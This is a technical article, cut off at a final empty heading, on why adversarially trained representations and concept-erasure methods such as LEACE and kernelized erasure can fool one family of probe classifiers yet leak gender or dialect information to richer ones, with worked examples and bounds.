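# Why adversarially aligned representations fail against new classifier families, and what this predicts for concept erasure

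## Domain-adversarial training, concept erasure and what counts as erased

The first layers of a neural network, the encoder, turn an input such as a text or an image into a vector of numbers called the representation, and the later layers compute the answer from that vector. The representation usually contains more information than the answer requires. For example, a network that sorts biographies by profession will often encode the person's gender too. Adversarial representation learning trains the encoder to leave such information out. Engineers train a second classifier, the adversary (also called the discriminator), to predict the unwanted information from the representation, while adjusting the encoder to make those predictions worse.

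Domain adaptation and concept erasure both rely on this procedure. Domain adaptation uses it to try to remove information about which dataset, or domain, an example came from, while concept erasure targets an attribute such as gender or race, called the concept. In either field, anyone can train a new classifier, called a probe or attacker, on the finished representations to test whether the information is still there.

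### Two losses and a reversed gradient

Domain adaptation addresses a common problem in which a developer has many labelled examples from one source but only unlabelled examples from the setting where the classifier will be used. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) proposed adversarial training for this problem, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) extended the method with more theory and experiments. In one of their tests, the labelled source domain is MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits on plain backgrounds. The unlabelled target domain, MNIST-M, shows the same kind of digits blended into patches of colour photographs.

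The network has an encoder, a label predictor that classifies the digit, and an adversary that predicts the domain.

1. The encoder turns a batch of 128 images, half from each domain, into representations.
2. The label predictor reads the source representations, and its errors give the label loss, L_y. The target images have no labels, so they contribute nothing here.
3. The adversary reads all the representations, and its errors in telling source from target give the domain loss, L_d.
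4. The label predictor's weights move so as to lower L_y, and the adversary's weights move so as to lower L_d. The encoder's weights move so as to lower L_y and *raise* L_d.

A single expression covers all of this:

E = L_y − λ · L_d

The minimax objective is to find a saddle point of E, where the encoder and label predictor cannot make E smaller and the adversary cannot make it larger. The number λ sets how much weight the encoder gives to confusing the adversary relative to classifying digits correctly.

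Standard training software has no built-in way to make one part of a network minimise a loss while another part maximises it. Attaching the adversary directly to the encoder would train both to lower L_d, so the encoder would learn to make the domains easier to tell apart. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with the gradient reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the adversary and has no weights. It leaves the representation unchanged on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before the gradient reaches the encoder. The rest of training is ordinary gradient descent. They raised λ from 0 to 1 during training because the adversary's early gradients are mostly noise. After training, they needed only the encoder and the label predictor.

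The method tries to give source and target representations the same distribution, so that a label predictor that works on one should work on the other. This holds only if a given representation goes with the same label in both domains. L_d measures how different the two distributions are only when the adversary is the best classifier available for the current representations. In practice, the adversary gets one small update for each update of the encoder, so the representations keep changing while it learns. For MNIST, Ganin and colleagues used an adversary with a single hidden layer of 100 units to save time, and they describe their choices of domain classifier as arbitrary.

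A network trained on MNIST alone classified 52.25% of MNIST-M digits correctly, and domain-adversarial training raised this to 76.66%. A network trained on labelled MNIST-M images reached 95.96%, so the method closed somewhat more than half of the gap. It did not help a network trained on MNIST to classify photographs of house numbers, where accuracy stayed at about 25%.

### The same objective with a concept in place of the domain

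Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, started from decisions about credit, insurance and hiring, which ought not to depend on a person's race or gender. Leaving those fields out of the data is no protection when the text itself gives them away. They therefore trained an encoder *h* for tweets together with a task classifier *c* and an adversary. The adversary minimises its loss in predicting the protected attribute *z*. The encoder and task classifier minimise

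L(c(h(x)), y) − L(adv(h(x)), z)

where *x* is the tweet and *y* the task label. Write "domain" for *z* and this is Ganin and Lempitsky's objective with λ set to 1. Elazar and Goldberg even implemented it with the gradient reversal layer. One practical difference is that their task labels cover every example, whereas in domain adaptation they cover the source domain only.

In *Representation via Representations*, Deng, Ding and colleagues (2020) carried the idea in the other direction. To build a medical classifier that would still work at a hospital that had supplied no training data, they took an algorithm from work on fair representations and treated the domain as the sensitive attribute.

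Erasure can also happen after the encoder has been trained. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) divides the methods into those that retrain the language model and post-hoc methods, which leave the model unchanged and apply a function, the eraser, to its finished, "frozen" representations. Some post-hoc erasers keep the minimax form exactly, such as R-LACE, which uses an adversary limited to linear classifiers. Others resemble it more loosely. Iterative nullspace projection, for example, repeatedly trains a linear classifier for the concept and projects away the direction that classifier uses. Still others replace the adversary with a statistical measure of dependence between representation and concept. Findings from domain-adversarial training therefore apply most directly to erasers with a learned adversary.

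### What each field needs from the result

Domain adaptation aims to predict labels correctly on the target domain, so it is judged by its accuracy there. Ganin and colleagues trained new linear classifiers to tell the domains apart in some of their smaller networks, but they did this to check the mechanism. Nobody is harmed if an analyst can still tell which images came from MNIST-M, as long as the label predictor ignores the information the analyst used. The developer also controls which classifier will use the representation.

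Concept erasure is harder because an opponent may choose the probe. Akbari and colleagues describe the goal as protection against all adversaries. Success depends on how little the strongest probe recovers, weighed against utility, which is how well the erased representation still serves its intended task. Elazar and Goldberg noted in 2018 that earlier work on text had used adversarial training mainly to improve transfer between domains or languages, and had not directly evaluated what could be recovered from the representations.

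Invariance and accuracy can conflict. In *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*, Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019) studied classifiers that must work on domains absent from training. They proved that if the domain and the label are statistically dependent, and the input determines the label without error, no encoder can be both perfectly invariant and perfectly accurate. In one of their examples, a wearable-sensor dataset where each user is a domain, some unathletic users avoided jogging, so knowing something about the user helps to predict the activity. They recommend keeping as much domain information as the label itself implies, because invariance is only a means to better classification.

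In concept erasure, the same residue would be a failure. The proof doesn't depend on any special property of domains, so it also applies to concepts. Wherever profession and gender are correlated, removing gender completely must lower accuracy on profession, and the developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

### The datasets and their baselines

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset of the same name, the most familiar test bed for erasure. It contains 397,340 short English biographies collected from the web, covering 28 occupations. The task is to predict the occupation from the text after the first sentence, and the concept is binary gender, inferred from pronouns. Deleting words was not enough to remove the effect of gender. With first names and pronouns removed, the classifiers still recognised men and women in the same occupation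 at different rates. These gaps correlated with the share of women in each occupation at 0.71 to 0.74, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 before the removal.

The DIAL data are tweets from a corpus that Blodgett and colleagues published in 2016. The concept is dialect, either African-American English or Standard American English, which researchers use as a proxy for the writer's race. An automatic method assigned the dialect labels from the writer's location and the words of the tweet, so the text predicts the label unusually well. Elazar and Goldberg reached 83.9% accuracy when they trained a network directly to predict it. The two tasks to preserve are predicting whether a tweet is happy or sad (DIAL-Sentiment), which the researchers labelled using emojis they then removed, and predicting whether it originally addressed another user (DIAL-Mention).

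A probe's accuracy on a concept means little without the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the more common value. Leakage is how many percentage points the probe scores above that baseline. The baseline differs between datasets and between versions of the same dataset. Elazar and Goldberg balanced their DIAL data, while *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) used the other three versions below.

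| Dataset | Concept baseline | Task baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | 53.7% (male) | about 30% (professor) |
| DIAL-Sentiment, 2026 version | 63.07% (Standard American English) | 54.57% (happy) |
| DIAL-Mention, 2026 version | 50% | 50% |
| DIAL, both tasks, 2018 version | 50% | 50% |

After Simai and colleagues erased gender on Bias in Bios, a probe predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, and a second classifier predicted profession with about 74%. A constant guess would get gender right 53.7% of the time, so leakage is about 2.3 points. The same 56% would be 6 points above a constant guess on DIAL-Mention and 7 points below one on the 2026 version of DIAL-Sentiment. For profession, the baseline is the 30% that comes from always answering "professor". Simai and colleagues call 56% approximately random chance, which is a fair description of how little gender information remains.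 But on a test set of 100,000 biographies, sampling error would be about 0.2 points, so a gap of 2.3 points would be a real trace of gender.

Accuracy can also miss a leak. Suppose an erased representation splits tweets into two equal groups, one 55% Standard American English and the other 71%. The best guess is Standard American English in both groups, so the most accurate probe scores 63%, the same as the baseline, even though the representation still contains information about dialect. A loss that scores the predicted probabilities would detect this information. The formal definition therefore specifies a loss as well as a classifier family, which is a set of classifiers of one form, such as all linear models or all neural networks of a given shape. A representation is guarded against a family if no classifier in it predicts the concept better than a constant guess under that loss.

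### Three ways to hold up

People who say an erasure "holds up" may have any of three tests in mind, and a representation can pass one and fail another.

The mildest test uses a new probe from the adversary's own family. Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder after training, then trained an attacker with the same architecture as the adversary on the representations, without access to the encoder or the tweets. Such attackers often succeed. When they do, the family already contained a useful classifier, but the adversary had not converged to it by the end of training.

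A probe from another classifier family is a stricter test of an eraser. An eraser that defeats every linear classifier might be tested with a neural network, and one that defeats a kernel method (a classifier that is linear after a fixed nonlinear transformation of its input) might be tested with a different kernel method. Akbari and colleagues criticize earlier kernel-based erasers for protecting only against a specific class of adversaries. The result of such a test depends heavily on the choice of probe. Simai and colleagues warn that a weak probe makes an eraser look better than it is. They used networks with five hidden layers, trained each from three random starts and kept the highest score, whereas much of the earlier work used a single hidden layer of 100 units.

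Finally, the data may change. An eraser fitted to web biographies might later process job applications, where men and women may signal gender in other words. Elazar and Goldberg also tested on a further 166,000 unseen tweets, but these came from the original corpus. Such a test shows whether the erasure depended on the particular training examples, but little about how it would work on a population that writes differently. Researchers have studied changes of this kind far more in domain adaptation than in concept erasure, though they have mostly tested whether the labels can still be predicted, and seldom whether the hidden information becomes recoverable again.

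Domain-adversarial training has thus produced many encoders whose adversaries could not identify the domain, with both successes and failures on the target domain. For concept erasure, we need to know what a probe that the encoder was not trained against will find. How well do the domain-adversarial results predict this, and for which of the three tests?

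## What fooling one class of classifiers implies for another

A probe can predict a concept that an adversary could not because different classifiers respond to different properties of the data. To exclude sampling error, we assume unlimited data, so any classifier's average loss can be computed exactly. Let Z be the representation and C the concept, and let P and Q be the distributions of Z in the two concept groups (in domain adaptation, the two domains). Perfect erasure makes P and Q identical, but an adversary can compare them only through the functions in its own family.

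### The distance between two groups, relative to a family

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs*, analysed such comparisons for generative adversarial networks, where a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator tries to distinguish them from real data. For a family F of functions, they use the distance

d_F(P, Q) = max over f in F of ( E_P[f(Z)] − E_Q[f(Z)] )

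where E_P[f(Z)] is the average of f in group P. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, which the functions in F may approach without reaching.) They assume that F contains the negative of each of its functions, so the order of the groups does not matter.

The choice of F determines what the distance measures. If F is the set of linear functions whose weight vector has length at most 1, d_F is the distance between the two group means, and differences in spread or shape do not affect it. If F is the set of all functions with values between 0 and 1, d_F is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Adding functions to F can raise d_F but never lower it.

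Domain adaptation has its own version, the H-divergence, which Ganin and colleagues used to justify domain-adversarial training. Here H is a family of classifiers h that output 0 or 1:

d_H(P, Q) = 2 · max over h in H of | P(h(Z) = 1) − Q(h(Z) = 1) |

Apart from the factor of 2, this is d_F for classifiers with yes-or-no outputs. It translates directly into balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracies in the two groups. If h = 1 stands for "group Q", the balanced accuracy is

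½ · [P(h = 0) + Q(h = 1)] = ½ + ½ · [Q(h = 1) − P(h = 1)]

The best classifier in H therefore scores ½ + d_H/4 if H contains the opposite of each of its classifiers. A best score of 60% corresponds to an H-divergence of 0.4.

A similar link holds for functions with graded outputs. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) shows that the distance between the two groups equals the negative of the lowest average loss of a suitable binary classifier. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) extends the definition of distance to discriminators trained with a logarithmic loss, the usual loss for adversaries too.

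Now remove every restriction on the family. The best possible classifier answers "Q" wherever Z is more probable under Q than under P, and the difference Q(h = 1) − P(h = 1) then equals the total variation distance, TV. Hence

best balanced accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) use this equivalence in *Fair Representation* to define how fair a representation is. The total variation between P and Q is at most α exactly when no predictor exceeds a balanced accuracy of ½ + α/2. If the total variation is 0.1, some predictor reaches 55%, and no predictor can exceed 50% exactly when P = Q.

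Balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy when the groups are equal in size, as *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) notes for the corresponding error rates. When the groups are unequal, it can reveal a leak that ordinary accuracy misses. In the earlier example, the erased tweets fall into two equal clusters, one 55% Standard American English and the other 71%. No probe can beat the 63% baseline in ordinary accuracy. But a probe that predicts Standard American English only for the second cluster correctly classifies 56.3% of the Standard American English tweets and 60.8% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 58.6%.

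### When one family covers another

Suppose an adversary with family F has failed, so d_F is small, and an attacker arrives with family G. Whether the attacker must fail too depends on how well functions in F can imitate functions in G. Assume that for every g in G there is an f in F such that g(z) differs from R · f(z) by at most e, at every z. Write g = R · f + r, where the remainder r lies between −e and e. Then

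E_P[g] − E_Q[g] = R · (E_P[f] − E_Q[f]) + (E_P[r] − E_Q[r]) ≤ R · d_F(P, Q) + 2e

This holds for every g in G, so

d_G(P, Q) ≤ R · d_F(P, Q) + 2e

The same argument works if g is close to a weighted sum of several functions from F plus a constant. R is then the sum of the absolute weights, and the constant cancels. The remainder only needs to be small on average in each group. This matters for probes with hard thresholds, because no continuous function can closely match a jump from 0 to 1 at every point.

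The protection this rule gives depends mainly on R. Take R = 20, e = 0.02, and functions with values between 0 and 1. If the adversary is held to 50.1% balanced accuracy, d_F = 0.002, so d_G is at most 0.08 and no probe in G exceeds 54%. If the adversary reaches 51%, the limit for G rises to 72%. At 52.5%, the bound on d_G is above 1, so it no longer limits the probe's accuracy. A stronger probe may therefore score well above chance even when the adversary scores close to chance and can approximate the probe's functions.

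If F cannot approximate g at all, fooling F gives no protection against g. Zhang and colleagues prove a general form of this. If E_P[f] = E_Q[f] for every f in F, the equality also holds for every weighted sum of these functions (the linear span of F). If those sums can approximate every bounded continuous function, then d_F = 0 implies P = Q. On a compact space (roughly, a closed region of finite size), this condition is also necessary. If the sums cannot approximate all of those functions, then d_F = 0 for some pair of different distributions.

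Linear functions don't meet this condition, because a sum of linear functions is still linear. Even single neurons meet it, as do larger neural networks, if the activation function is not a polynomial and the weights can take any value. This is because sums of neurons form networks that can approximate any continuous function. For ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise, the condition holds even if the weights are bounded. Zhang and colleagues extend the result to discriminators trained with other losses, under a similar condition on the network before its final activation.

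In principle, then, even the small adversary of 100 hidden units that Ganin and colleagues used on MNIST could be enough to establish perfect alignment, but only if it could not distinguish P from Q at all. Training never reaches that point, and Zhang and colleagues note that d_F can be very small while P and Q are far apart by stricter measures. The ratio between a standard distance and the neural distance has no upper limit. Larger networks make better adversaries because they need a smaller R to approximate a given probe.

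The training objective does not favour actually removing the concept either. An encoder can lower the adversary's success equally well by discarding the concept or by storing it in a form that functions in F cannot detect. When the same information also helps with the main task, storing it gives a lower total loss.

### Why an adversary's score is only a lower bound

Most adversaries output probabilities, r(c | z), and train to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log r(C | Z). This loss splits into two parts:

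cross-entropy = H(C | Z) + average KL divergence from p(c | Z) to r(c | Z)

H(C | Z) is the uncertainty about the concept that remains for an ideal observer who knows Z, and p(c | z) are the true probabilities. The KL divergence measures how far the adversary's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore at least H(C | Z). The mutual information, which is the total information that Z carries about C, is I(Z; C) = H(C) − H(C | Z), so

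I(Z; C) ≥ H(C) − cross-entropy

For a concept that splits the data evenly, H(C) is 1 bit. If an adversary's cross-entropy is 0.97 bits, at least 0.03 bits of information about the concept remain. If its cross-entropy is 1 bit, we learn only that at least 0 bits remain, which was already certain. A better probe can raise this lower bound, but no probe can give an upper bound on the information that remains.

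The same inequality is harmless for the label predictor in domain-adversarial training. A low label loss proves that the representation contains information about the label, but a high adversary loss can't prove that it lacks information about C. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (Moyer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) identifies this as a weakness of the whole approach, because the adversarial objective equals the mutual information only if the adversary is the best possible predictor. With a weaker adversary, the encoder lowers a quantity that the true leakage may exceed by up to H(C). The paper suggests training the adversary for longer, and proposes replacing it with a penalty that bounds the mutual information from above.

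The best that a whole family can do has a name of its own. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the V-information from Z to C as

I_V(Z → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | Z)

where H_V(C | Z) is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in the family V achieves with Z, and H_V(C) is the lowest it achieves without Z. With no restriction on V, this is ordinary mutual information. Their motivating case is an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the opponent's plans but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. A representation can have the same property. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes, a highly nonlinear encoding may contain much information in total and little that a given family can use.

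For any adversary in V, provided that V includes the constant predictors,

H(C) − the adversary's cross-entropy ≤ I_V(Z → C) ≤ I(Z; C)

A representation is guarded against V under the logarithmic loss when I_V is zero. Practical leakage scores often estimate I_V. For example, *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) subtracts the best probe's loss from the best constant predictor's loss. The probe is linear, so a score of zero indicates guarding only against linear classifiers.

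An adversary's score underestimates leakage by the adversary's cross-entropy minus H(C | Z), and this gap has three sources. Approximation error is the difference between H(C | Z) and the cross-entropy of the best member of the adversary's family, which neither longer training nor more data can reduce. Estimation error arises because the member that fits a finite sample best may not be the best for the whole population, and it vanishes with unlimited data. Optimisation error is the gap between the member that fits the sample best and the adversary that training produced.

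These errors show up in different tests of an erasure. Elazar and Goldberg trained a new attacker with the adversary's own architecture. This test could expose optimisation error and, to some extent, estimation error, but not approximation error, which only a probe from a richer family can reveal. Training the adversary for longer between encoder updates would reduce optimisation error.

### Two groups with the same mean

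A one-dimensional example shows how large approximation error can be. Suppose two groups are equal in size and Z is normally distributed with mean 0 in both, with variance 1 in the "narrow" group and 4 in the "wide" group. Values of Z far from 0 are more likely to come from the wide group.

Logistic regression models the probability of the wide group as σ(a + bZ), where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Because both distributions are symmetric around zero, replacing b with −b leaves the average loss unchanged. The loss is also convex, meaning that its value midway between two settings is never above the average of its values at those settings. Since 0 is midway between b and −b, b = 0 is at least as good as any other value. The best logistic regression therefore does not use Z and outputs 50% for everyone, with a cross-entropy of exactly 1 bit.

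Other rules do better. The two densities cross at Z = ±1.36, where Z² = (8/3) · ln 2. A classifier that predicts "wide" when Z is above 1.36 is right for 91.3% of the narrow group and 24.8% of the wide group. One that also predicts "wide" when Z is below −1.36 is right for 82.6% and 49.7%. No classifier can beat this second one, because it picks the more probable group at every value of Z.

| Probe | Rule it arrives at | Accuracy |
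|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on Z | 50% probability for everyone | 50% |
| Best single threshold on Z | "wide" if Z is above 1.36 | 58.1% |
| Best threshold on the absolute value of Z | "wide" if Z is above 1.36 or below −1.36 | 66.1% |

The total variation distance is 0.323, and (1 + 0.323)/2 gives the same 66.1%. The mutual information, by numerical integration, is about 0.13 bits. A logistic adversary would estimate zero leakage even with unlimited data and perfect training, so the whole 0.13 bits is approximation error. The transfer rule correctly gives no guarantee here. No linear function approximates the best probe better than the constant ½, so e = ½ and the bound on d_G is 1, the highest value it can take.

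*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves that this example is typical of linear guardedness. Z is guarded against all predictors of the form b + WZ, under every loss that is convex in the prediction, if and only if its mean is the same in every concept group.

One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction. For a linear predictor, the average prediction is b + W · (group mean). If the group means are equal, every group has the same average prediction, so a constant predictor that outputs this value does at least as well as the linear predictor.

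For the other direction, suppose a constant is the best linear predictor under cross-entropy. Set C = 1 for group Q, and let p be the share of examples in that group. The gradient with respect to the weights is zero at the optimum. At the constant predictor, this gradient is p times the difference between the overall mean of Z and its mean in group Q, so Z has the same mean in group Q as in the other examples.

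Belrose and colleagues use this theorem to build an eraser, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which equalises the means with the smallest possible change to the representation. It rescales Z so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, removes the part correlated with the concept, and reverses the scaling. For a binary concept, it removes at most one direction. LEACE would not change the narrow and wide groups, because their means are already equal.

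### What the linear guarantee leaves open

The abstract of *LEACE* describes a method that "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept", which is broader than the theorem. A single threshold on Z is a linear classifier in the ordinary sense, and it identifies the group with 58.1% accuracy in an example where the theorem's condition holds. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only convex losses. Accuracy is not a convex loss, since it counts a prediction as right or wrong and ignores how far it lies from the threshold.

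The gap can be much wider. Suppose that Z = 0 for everyone in group P, while in group Q three quarters have Z = 1 and one quarter have Z = −3. Both means are 0, so a constant minimises every convex loss among linear predictors. Yet the rule "Q if Z is above ½" is right for all of P and three quarters of Q, an accuracy of 87.5%. Logistic regression does not learn this rule because confident mistakes on the points at −3 would produce large losses that cancel the gains elsewhere. Making such points rarer and more distant brings the threshold's accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%.

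*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) also separates loss from accuracy, using a model that always gives the correct group a probability just above ½. The model has perfect accuracy, but its loss is close to that of a constant prediction. This example covers only one setting of the model's weights. With larger weights, the same model would have a low loss, so the representation would not be guarded at all.

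Ranking measures have the same problem as accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that even when two groups have equal means, a linear score can still be informative under AUROC, the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. In the example with outliers at −3, Z has an AUROC of 0.75. But a popular check is to train a logistic regression to its optimum on the same data that LEACE was fitted to. That regression must output a constant, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 and the check only confirms the algebra.

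This matters for fairness because decisions usually involve a cut-off. Belrose and colleagues show that linear guardedness is equivalent to "statistical parity" for linear predictors, by which they mean the same *average score* in every group. An employer who interviews everyone scoring above 1.36 would still invite 8.7% of the narrow group and 24.8% of the wide group.

An exact guarantee for accuracy would require far more. If the groups are equal in size and no threshold on any linear score beats 50% accuracy, then every linear score has the same distribution in both groups. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, P and Q are then identical, so no probe of any kind can tell the groups apart. A method that removes one direction generally cannot guarantee this.

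### Kernels and the features they add

The most direct way to cover more probes is to add features. A kernel κ measures the similarity of two vectors as the dot product of their transformed versions, κ(x, y) = Φ(x) · Φ(y). The feature map Φ is fixed in advance, and a kernel classifier is a linear model on Φ(Z). *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to turn linear adversarial erasure into a nonlinear method.

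Take the polynomial kernel of degree 2. For single numbers it is

(xy + 1)² = x²y² + 2xy + 1

which is the dot product of the features (x², √2·x, 1) and (y², √2·y, 1). In two dimensions the same construction gives six features. A logistic regression with these features solves the problem of the narrow and wide groups exactly, because the true log-odds of the wide group are (3/8) · Z² − ln 2. Its cross-entropy is about 0.87 bits, so it extracts all of the 0.13 bits that the linear model missed.

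The LEACE theorem also applies to kernel families, with Φ(Z) in place of Z. Guarding against the degree-2 family requires all its features to have equal averages in the two groups, which means the groups must have equal means and covariances. Groups that differ only in skewness meet this condition, but a classifier with a degree-3 kernel could tell them apart. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ · ‖x − y‖²), has infinitely many features, and equal averages of all of them imply that P = Q.

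Some probes can still recover a concept after it has been erased in the Gaussian kernel's feature space. Akbari and colleagues explain that linear erasure in a feature space protects against linear classifiers in that same space, but other classifiers can exploit nonlinear patterns that remain there.

The narrow and wide groups are an example, with two features, Z and Z². The average of Z is 0 in both groups, while the average of Z² is 1 in one and 4 in the other. LEACE therefore keeps the first feature and replaces the second with its overall average, 2.5. No linear model on the erased pair (Z, 2.5) does better than a constant under a convex loss, but an attacker can square the first feature and get back to 66.1%. Because the erased pair no longer has the form (Z, Z²), its averages can be equal across groups while the averages of the original features, recomputed from what the attacker receives,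 still differ. Akbari and colleagues add that the approach would guarantee independence only if the transformed data were approximately Gaussian, since zero correlation implies independence for jointly Gaussian variables.

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues make two further approximations in their method. They replace the full feature map with a smaller one to keep the computation manageable. They also train a neural network to produce ordinary vectors whose features resemble the erased ones, because many applications need such a vector rather than a list of kernel features. The method could block adversaries that used the same kernel as the eraser, but it did not protect against different nonlinear adversaries. The transfer rule predicts this failure wherever the attacker's functions are hard to imitate with the eraser's.

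### Linear models that bring a concept back

Computation on Z can increase V-information about C, although the data-processing inequality prevents it from increasing ordinary mutual information. In the example of the narrow and wide groups, the V-information about the group for logistic regression is zero from Z but about 0.13 bits from Z². Squaring makes information that was already in Z usable by logistic regression. Any later stage of a system can likewise make information left in an erased representation usable, even if that stage is linear apart from its final choice of a class.

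Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell studied this problem for log-linear models, which include logistic regression and its multiclass version, softmax classification. For example, a developer might erase gender so that log-linear models cannot predict it, then train another log-linear model to predict profession. The question is whether someone can infer gender from the predicted profession.

If the later model chooses between two classes, its predictions provably leak no more about gender than the level to which the representation was guarded. The proof assumes that the models predicting gender output only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ, depending on which side of a line the representation Z falls. Thresholding a linear score and then applying such a model gives another model of the same kind, so these models can't predict gender better from the later model's output than from Z itself.

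Without this restriction the result fails. The narrow and wide groups are guarded against ordinary logistic regression, yet a two-class prediction that changes at Z = 1.36 reveals the group with 58.1% accuracy. The authors also give a version based on accuracy. If the groups are equal in size and no binary log-linear model predicts the concept with an accuracy more than ε above the baseline, then the rate at which a binary log-linear classifier predicts either class differs between the groups by at most 2ε. (They add up the gaps for both classes, which gives 4ε.)

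With more than two classes, a classifier's predictions can fully reveal gender. In the paper's construction, the data form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. Men occupy the upper right and lower left quadrants and women the other two, in equal numbers. Both groups then have their mean at the centre, so logistic regression trained to predict gender learns a constant. A softmax classifier with four classes can identify the quadrant, and therefore the gender, using the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) multiplied by a large number. The paper generalises this to any arrangement in which straight boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one group.

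This arrangement is guarded only under a convex loss. A single line that cuts off one cluster classifies gender with 75% accuracy, so the arrangement would fail both the accuracy-based definition and the two-probability definition. The contrast between two and four classes therefore depends partly on a change in the definition of "guarded".

Their experiment is closer to practice. They took representations of the biographies in Bias in Bios from the language model BERT and erased gender with R-LACE, the method with a linear adversary. Log-linear models then predicted gender at most 2% above the majority baseline. Next they trained a two-stage attacker that first gives each biography one of K labels, then predicts gender from the label alone. With 4 to 8 labels, it recovered almost all the information about gender. This attacker is a small neural network with K hidden units, so the erasure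 failed against a family only slightly larger than the one it was designed to block.

These labels were chosen to reveal gender, and a normal profession classifier need not leak as much. In the paper's tests with pairs of professions, classifiers trained for the task leaked much less than labels optimised for the attack. This is reassuring if a system outputs only a predicted profession, but not if a developer releases the representations themselves, because an attacker can then choose the labels.

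An attacker may also know the true task label, and this creates another family of probes: separate linear models for each value of the label. He and colleagues prove that erasure over the whole population cannot protect against these without a cost. Let Y be a binary profession label, with m₀ and m₁ the average representations in the two professions. Let a be the share of men with Y = 1, and b the share of women. If men and women had the same average within each profession, the overall averages would be

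men: (1 − a) · m₀ + a · m₁
women: (1 − b) · m₀ + b · m₁

LEACE makes the average representations of women and men equal across the whole dataset. Suppose the dataset contains only nurses and surgeons, and women and men also have the same average within each profession, m₁ for nurses and m₀ for surgeons. If a is the fraction of women who are nurses and b is the fraction of men who are nurses, the overall averages for women and men differ by (a − b) · (m₁ − m₀). This difference is zero only if the professions have the same gender balance or the same average representation. If women are more often nurses and men more often surgeons, LEACE must therefore either give nurses and surgeons the same average, which destroys the linear signal for predicting profession, or leave women and men with different averages within at least one profession. In the second case, a linear probe trained on that profession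 alone can detect gender, even though no linear predictor trained on everyone can.

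## Finite data, and bounds that cover every classifier

Developers have only samples from P and Q, the distributions of the representation in the two concept groups, and samples can make the groups look more different than they are. If P and Q are continuous, no two sampled vectors coincide, so an unrestricted classifier can memorise which group each vector came from and separate the two samples perfectly, even when P = Q.

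In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora and colleagues compared a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions with a random sample from it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two takes its highest possible value, log 2, as it would for two distributions with no overlap. The Wasserstein distance, which is the minimum average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, stays above 1.1 for any sample whose size is polynomial in d. A developer therefore has to restrict either the classifiers or the representations before using a sample to answer the question.

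### How a finite list of points fools an adversary

Restricting the classifiers makes the distance measurable. Take one fixed discriminator with outputs between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, its average over m examples misses its population average by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2mε²). A network with p parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but if we ignore small differences there are only about (L/ε)^p of them, where L measures how fast the output changes with the parameters. All of them are accurate at once, with high probability, when

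m ≥ c · p · log(Lp/ε) / ε²

for some constant c. With that many examples from each group, the best discriminator's success on the sample is within ε of its success in the population.

Let Q be the empirical distribution of the sample, which puts probability 1/m on each of m points drawn from P. The same inequality implies that no discriminator with p parameters can distinguish P from Q by more than ε, although the total variation distance between them is 1. More training data does not help, because the discriminator is limited by its number of parameters.

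An eraser could exploit this by sending each man to a vector from one list of m and each woman to a vector from another list of m, with all 2m vectors drawn from the same distribution. The adversary's average output on each list is within ε of its average on that distribution, so its balanced accuracy cannot exceed 50% by more than ε. A probe that stores the two lists identifies gender every time. Against a larger adversary, the eraser only needs longer lists, with length growing roughly in proportion to p.

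An adversary with 100 hidden units that reads a 768-dimensional BERT vector has p = 77,001 parameters. For ε = 0.1, the theorem requires lists of about p/ε² = 7.7 million points, before including the logarithm and the constant. Bias in Bios has fewer than 400,000 biographies, so the theorem does not prove that a dataset of this size could hide gender from this adversary. However, *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance* (2018) notes that bounds based on counting parameters can be quite loose, so a much shorter list may be enough.

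The result also shows only that such a representation exists. Gradient descent may never find it, though the adversarial loss does not penalize it. *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes special cases where a small neural net distance implies a small Wasserstein distance, provided that some generator can reproduce the data exactly. We have no comparable guarantee for an eraser trained against an arbitrary small network.

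### How many examples a test needs

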